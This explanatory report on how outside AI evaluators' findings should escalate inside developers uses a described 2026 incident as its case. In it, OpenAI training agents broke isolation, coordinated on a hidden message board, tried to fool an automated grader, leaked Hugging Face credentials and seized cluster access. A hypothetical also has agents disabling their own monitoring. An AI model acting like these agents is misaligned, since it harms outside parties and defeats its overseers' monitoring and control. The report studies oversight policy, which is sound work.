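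So some people at OpenAI had important facts two weeks before the attack, and other people had the authority to act on them. An escalation path takes findings from the first group to the second, and it needs five things. A trigger defines which findings count, ideally in words that need little judgement to apply, such as "any agent that contacts another outside its test environment". A named person receives the finding. That person has a deadline and a duty to answer in writing, even if nothing needs to change. If no answer comes, the finding automatically goes to someone more senior, so that nobody has to decide to bypass their boss.

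With such a trigger, someone senior would have heard about the message board by 27 June. This might not have prevented the attack, since the responders knew about the board and still did not think it serious enough to stop the run. But somebody would have had to write down why the run could safely continue, and would probably have read the agents' messages to each other first.

### Four places to send a finding

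For evaluators who work inside a developer, Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements, which differ in how far up a finding can go.

The simplest option is to have no set procedure. The evaluator tells the developer, which responds as it sees fit. This seems to have been the arrangement when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March. METR found a bug that left some agents' helper programs unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Having no procedure also requires the least of a company that has volunteered for scrutiny. But METR's report describes no step that would have followed if Anthropic had refused to fix the bug, and fixing a bug quickly is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that threatened a launch.

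A developer can instead name a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review the findings and oversee the response. This is easy to set up and ensures that someone outside the team being criticised sees the finding. But the employee may have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the standing to make the company take expensive action, and the evaluator then has no one else to turn to.

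If serious or unresolved findings can also go to the board or another oversight body, they reach people who may be able to overrule management. How much this helps depends on how independent the body is and whether it can compel action, which varies between developers. Another problem is that an evaluator who visits for three weeks may not learn until the next visit that the company never fixed anything.

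The last option is for the evaluator to send a largely unredacted report to a government body, perhaps only for legal violations or imminent threats to safety. An agency may be able to investigate and order repairs when the company's management and board have failed to act. But developers may not let evaluators in if a visit could lead to a report to the government.

Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating serious findings in tiers. Developers should start now with a senior employee, followed by the board or a similar body. A government tier would come later, because it is hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, and would handle particularly serious cases that the other tiers had failed to resolve. They leave open which findings should trigger each tier and set no time limits, so a company could adopt the whole scheme and still take months over an urgent finding.

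### How American auditors escalate

In the United States, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has since the 1990s required financial auditors of listed companies to act when they come across information indicating that an illegal act has or may have occurred. The auditor must determine whether such an act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the company's accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must also tell management "as soon as practicable" and make sure the board's audit committee knows.

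Often the company deals with the problem and the process ends there. But the auditor must report its conclusions directly to the full board if it finds that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure would justify an unusual audit report or the auditor's resignation.

From that point, the company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The auditor may resign, but it must still send the report.

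Private parties cannot sue an auditor over its conclusions in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send it. Both rules encourage the auditor to send the report. By contrast, an AI evaluator who reports a serious problem risks losing access or a contract, and usually faces no penalty for keeping quiet.

The rule is weaker in its early stages. "As soon as practicable" sets no fixed deadline, and an auditor that wants to keep its client has wide discretion to decide that management's response was adequate. The one-day deadlines apply only after the auditor has concluded that the response was inadequate.

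### The same steps with a clock

In a hypothetical case, an embedded evaluator finds on a Monday morning that agents in a live training run can switch off their own monitoring, and that two of them did so over the weekend. The evaluator's agreement with the developer copies section 10A but adds deadlines to the early steps.

| Time | What happens | Nearest step in section 10A |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The evaluator saves the logs and confirms that the finding meets a trigger in the agreement | The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely |
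| Monday, 13:00 | The evaluator notifies the head of safety in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee | The auditor informs management and makes sure the audit committee knows |
| Tuesday, 13:00 | The head of safety must have answered with a fix, a reasoned objection or an explanation | Management takes "timely" action, with no fixed deadline |
| Wednesday, 13:00 | The evaluator has tested the fix, found that agents can still get round it, and reported directly to the board | The auditor reports its conclusions to the board |
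| Thursday, 13:00 | The company must have notified a regulator and sent the evaluator a copy | The company notifies the SEC within one business day |
| Friday, 13:00 | If no copy came, the evaluator must have sent the regulator its own report, even if it has resigned | The auditor sends its report within one more business day |

If the first fix works, the matter ends on Wednesday and the regulator never hears about it, which gives the head of safety a good reason to fix the problem properly. If everyone at the company ignores the evaluator, the regulator still finds out by Friday.

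Four days may be too long. On Friday 10 July, an agent found and shared the login credentials of Hugging Face users, and by Sunday 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters. A deadline of one business day that started on the Friday would have expired on the Monday. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. Deadlines for cases involving AI agents should be set in hours, and somebody on call should be able to pause a run while the others deliberate.

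American AI evaluators also lack an obvious regulator to report to. California's SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, comes closest to providing one. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these duties fall on the developer rather than the evaluator. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer to escape control can also count if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called it a big problem that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, which is broadly true at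 the federal level.

### What METR and Redwood could investigate

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt carried out METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

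The researchers had roughly 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the data. The two return visits were important because the team at first had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers initially mistook "PHASEONE", a label that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, with a much fuller set of records, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

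OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they worked together and whether they hid it. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. So the report is good evidence about the agents but cannot establish why the June warning went no further.

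The volume of data also limited the researchers, who had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and the researchers could not rule out that the reviewing agents had sometimes misled them.

METR had already proposed a fuller kind of inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had blocked access to the main model even for its own researchers.

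OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR's, and said the outside work had informed its analysis. It planned to isolate test environments more strongly, monitor agents' reasoning more and centralise its response to incidents. Besides holding back its largest planned run, it had paused some other reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eight days earlier. It is hard to tell which of these substantial steps, if any, OpenAI took because of METR's findings, and no law required it to respond to each finding.

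OpenAI's board was at least partly informed. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, but by then the agents had already broken into another company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

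Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards.

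OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed this. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

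Outsiders cannot settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or how. It may have good legal reasons for that, and a company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, including those who work on safety. But Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI did not give them specifics in private either, which is harder to explain.

The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones (CNBC, 2026). Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. If employees do not know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, the cautious ones will talk to evaluators as little as possible. A written list of what staff may share with an evaluator would help honest employees and make a real violation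 easier to prove.

The three sent their concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, which would have been the next step in a tiered escalation path. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between internal and external safety staff. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. All three later criticised OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors as a retreat from the access Sam Altman had promised.

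### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job at a frontier AI developer is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. A catastrophic risk means the possibility of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

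SB 53 also creates something close to an escalation path at the largest developers. They must provide a channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

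However, SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list. Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI might therefore be protected if the danger he described was grave enough, but his conversations with METR probably would not be, however grave the danger. An employee who notices something alarming is legally safer telling the attorney general than telling an outside evaluator, even though the evaluator would probably understand the problem faster.

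An outside evaluator has even less protection, because SB 53 covers only the developer's employees. Charnock and colleagues propose filling this gap by contract. Individual evaluators should be able to take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation, and confidentiality clauses should allow this. These terms help only if the developer agrees to them. The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, protecting contractors and their staff as well as employees, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

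### Who settles a disagreement?

Many serious findings will lead to an argument. A developer may say that the evaluator doesn't need to see certain logs, or has misread them. Today, the developer usually wins arguments over access by withholding the logs. METR got its fuller dataset only because OpenAI agreed to supply it.

Kalkar and colleagues would take this choice away from the developer. Under their plan for IVOs, a developer that objected to a request for information would have to propose an alternative, such as a summary of the logs or a supervised viewing. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitration authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough, and its decision would be final and binding. The procedure resembles one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets platforms propose other data when researchers ask for access.

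The developer could respond to a finding by fixing the problem or objecting with reasons. The evaluator would then retest the system, including for any new faults the fix had caused. If they still disagreed about a technical point, a panel of one or more other IVOs would examine it. The administrator of the common fund would choose the panel and pay for it from a reserve. The panel would give an opinion rather than a ruling, and the record would show any remaining disagreement.

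This split makes sense. The work cannot continue until someone decides whether the evaluator gets the logs. A scientific disagreement can stay unresolved, and forcing a verdict could hide real uncertainty. In the two reports on the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI described agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated grader worked, rather than steal the answers. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also discussed the grader at length. But it affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that are trying to fool the grader. A panel could have compared the evidence for both explanations.

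The plan's weakness is that it sets no deadlines for the arbitration authority or the panel, so a developer could use an objection to delay an unwelcome finding until the model is obsolete. A simple remedy would be to let escalation continue during a dispute. In the invented case, the head of safety could object on Tuesday and ask for a panel, but the board and the regulator would still hear about the problem on schedule, with the objection attached.

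### Should an evaluator be able to stop a model?

Evaluators can already stop their own tests, and Anthropic now requires this ability for tests of its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Giving evaluators the power to stop a developer's training run or release would be a much bigger step.

The best argument for letting the evaluator halt a release is speed. The evaluator may be the first to understand the danger, and does not lose sales if the model is late. Every other step takes time and passes through people who might lose sales. Other industries have precedents. In the United States, according to Charnock and colleagues, nobody may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so an inspector can stop the line by walking out.

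A short stop also needs much less evidence than a long one. Suppose that halting a training run costs a developer $10 million a day, and that the danger, if real, would cause $3 billion of damage that a halt would prevent. A three-day halt costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance that the danger is real exceeds

$$\frac{30 \text{ million}}{3 \text{ billion}} = 1\%$$

A 90-day halt costs $900 million, so the chance would have to exceed 30% to justify it. An evaluator with one disturbing log file might well have enough evidence for a three-day halt but not for a 90-day one.

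The first argument against letting an evaluator stop a run is that this power could bias its measurements. After stopping a run, the evaluator has a reason to keep looking for problems, because finding the model harmless would show that the stop was a mistake that cost the developer millions. An evaluator may also hesitate to call a finding "serious" if doing so will halt a $1 billion project. A stop power would turn some findings into verdicts, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want them to be evidence.

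If an evaluator had the power to stop a release and did not use it, the developer could reasonably tell the public that the evaluator had let the model through. The evaluator would then have certified the model without testing everything a certificate should cover, and would share the blame if the model caused harm.

It is also unclear who would control an evaluator that could halt a developer's work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and neither voters nor shareholders chose them. A lawsuit over a mistaken halt could destroy an organisation of that size. The meat inspector, by contrast, works for a government department that answers for the decision and can survive being wrong. Developers would probably also share less with an outsider who could shut down their work. METR and Redwood worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, even though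 they had no power to stop anything.

The Hugging Face incident supports arguments both for and against giving evaluators the power to order a halt. A halt on 27 June could have prevented the attack, and OpenAI's staff chose not to order one. But those staff saw the message board and misjudged it, and the outside researchers needed several days and far more data to understand what the agents had been doing. An evaluator with the power to order a halt might have made the same mistake that evening.

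A better arrangement would let the evaluator force the developer to make a decision without making it for them. In the invented case, under a rule the developer had accepted in advance, the training run could pause automatically if the head of safety had not answered the evaluator's report by Tuesday at 13:00. The developer could restart it at any time, but only if a named executive signed a statement confirming that they had read the finding and explaining why they thought it was safe to continue. This would have no effect on an executive who was willing to sign anything, and the evaluator would then have to take the signed statement to the board.
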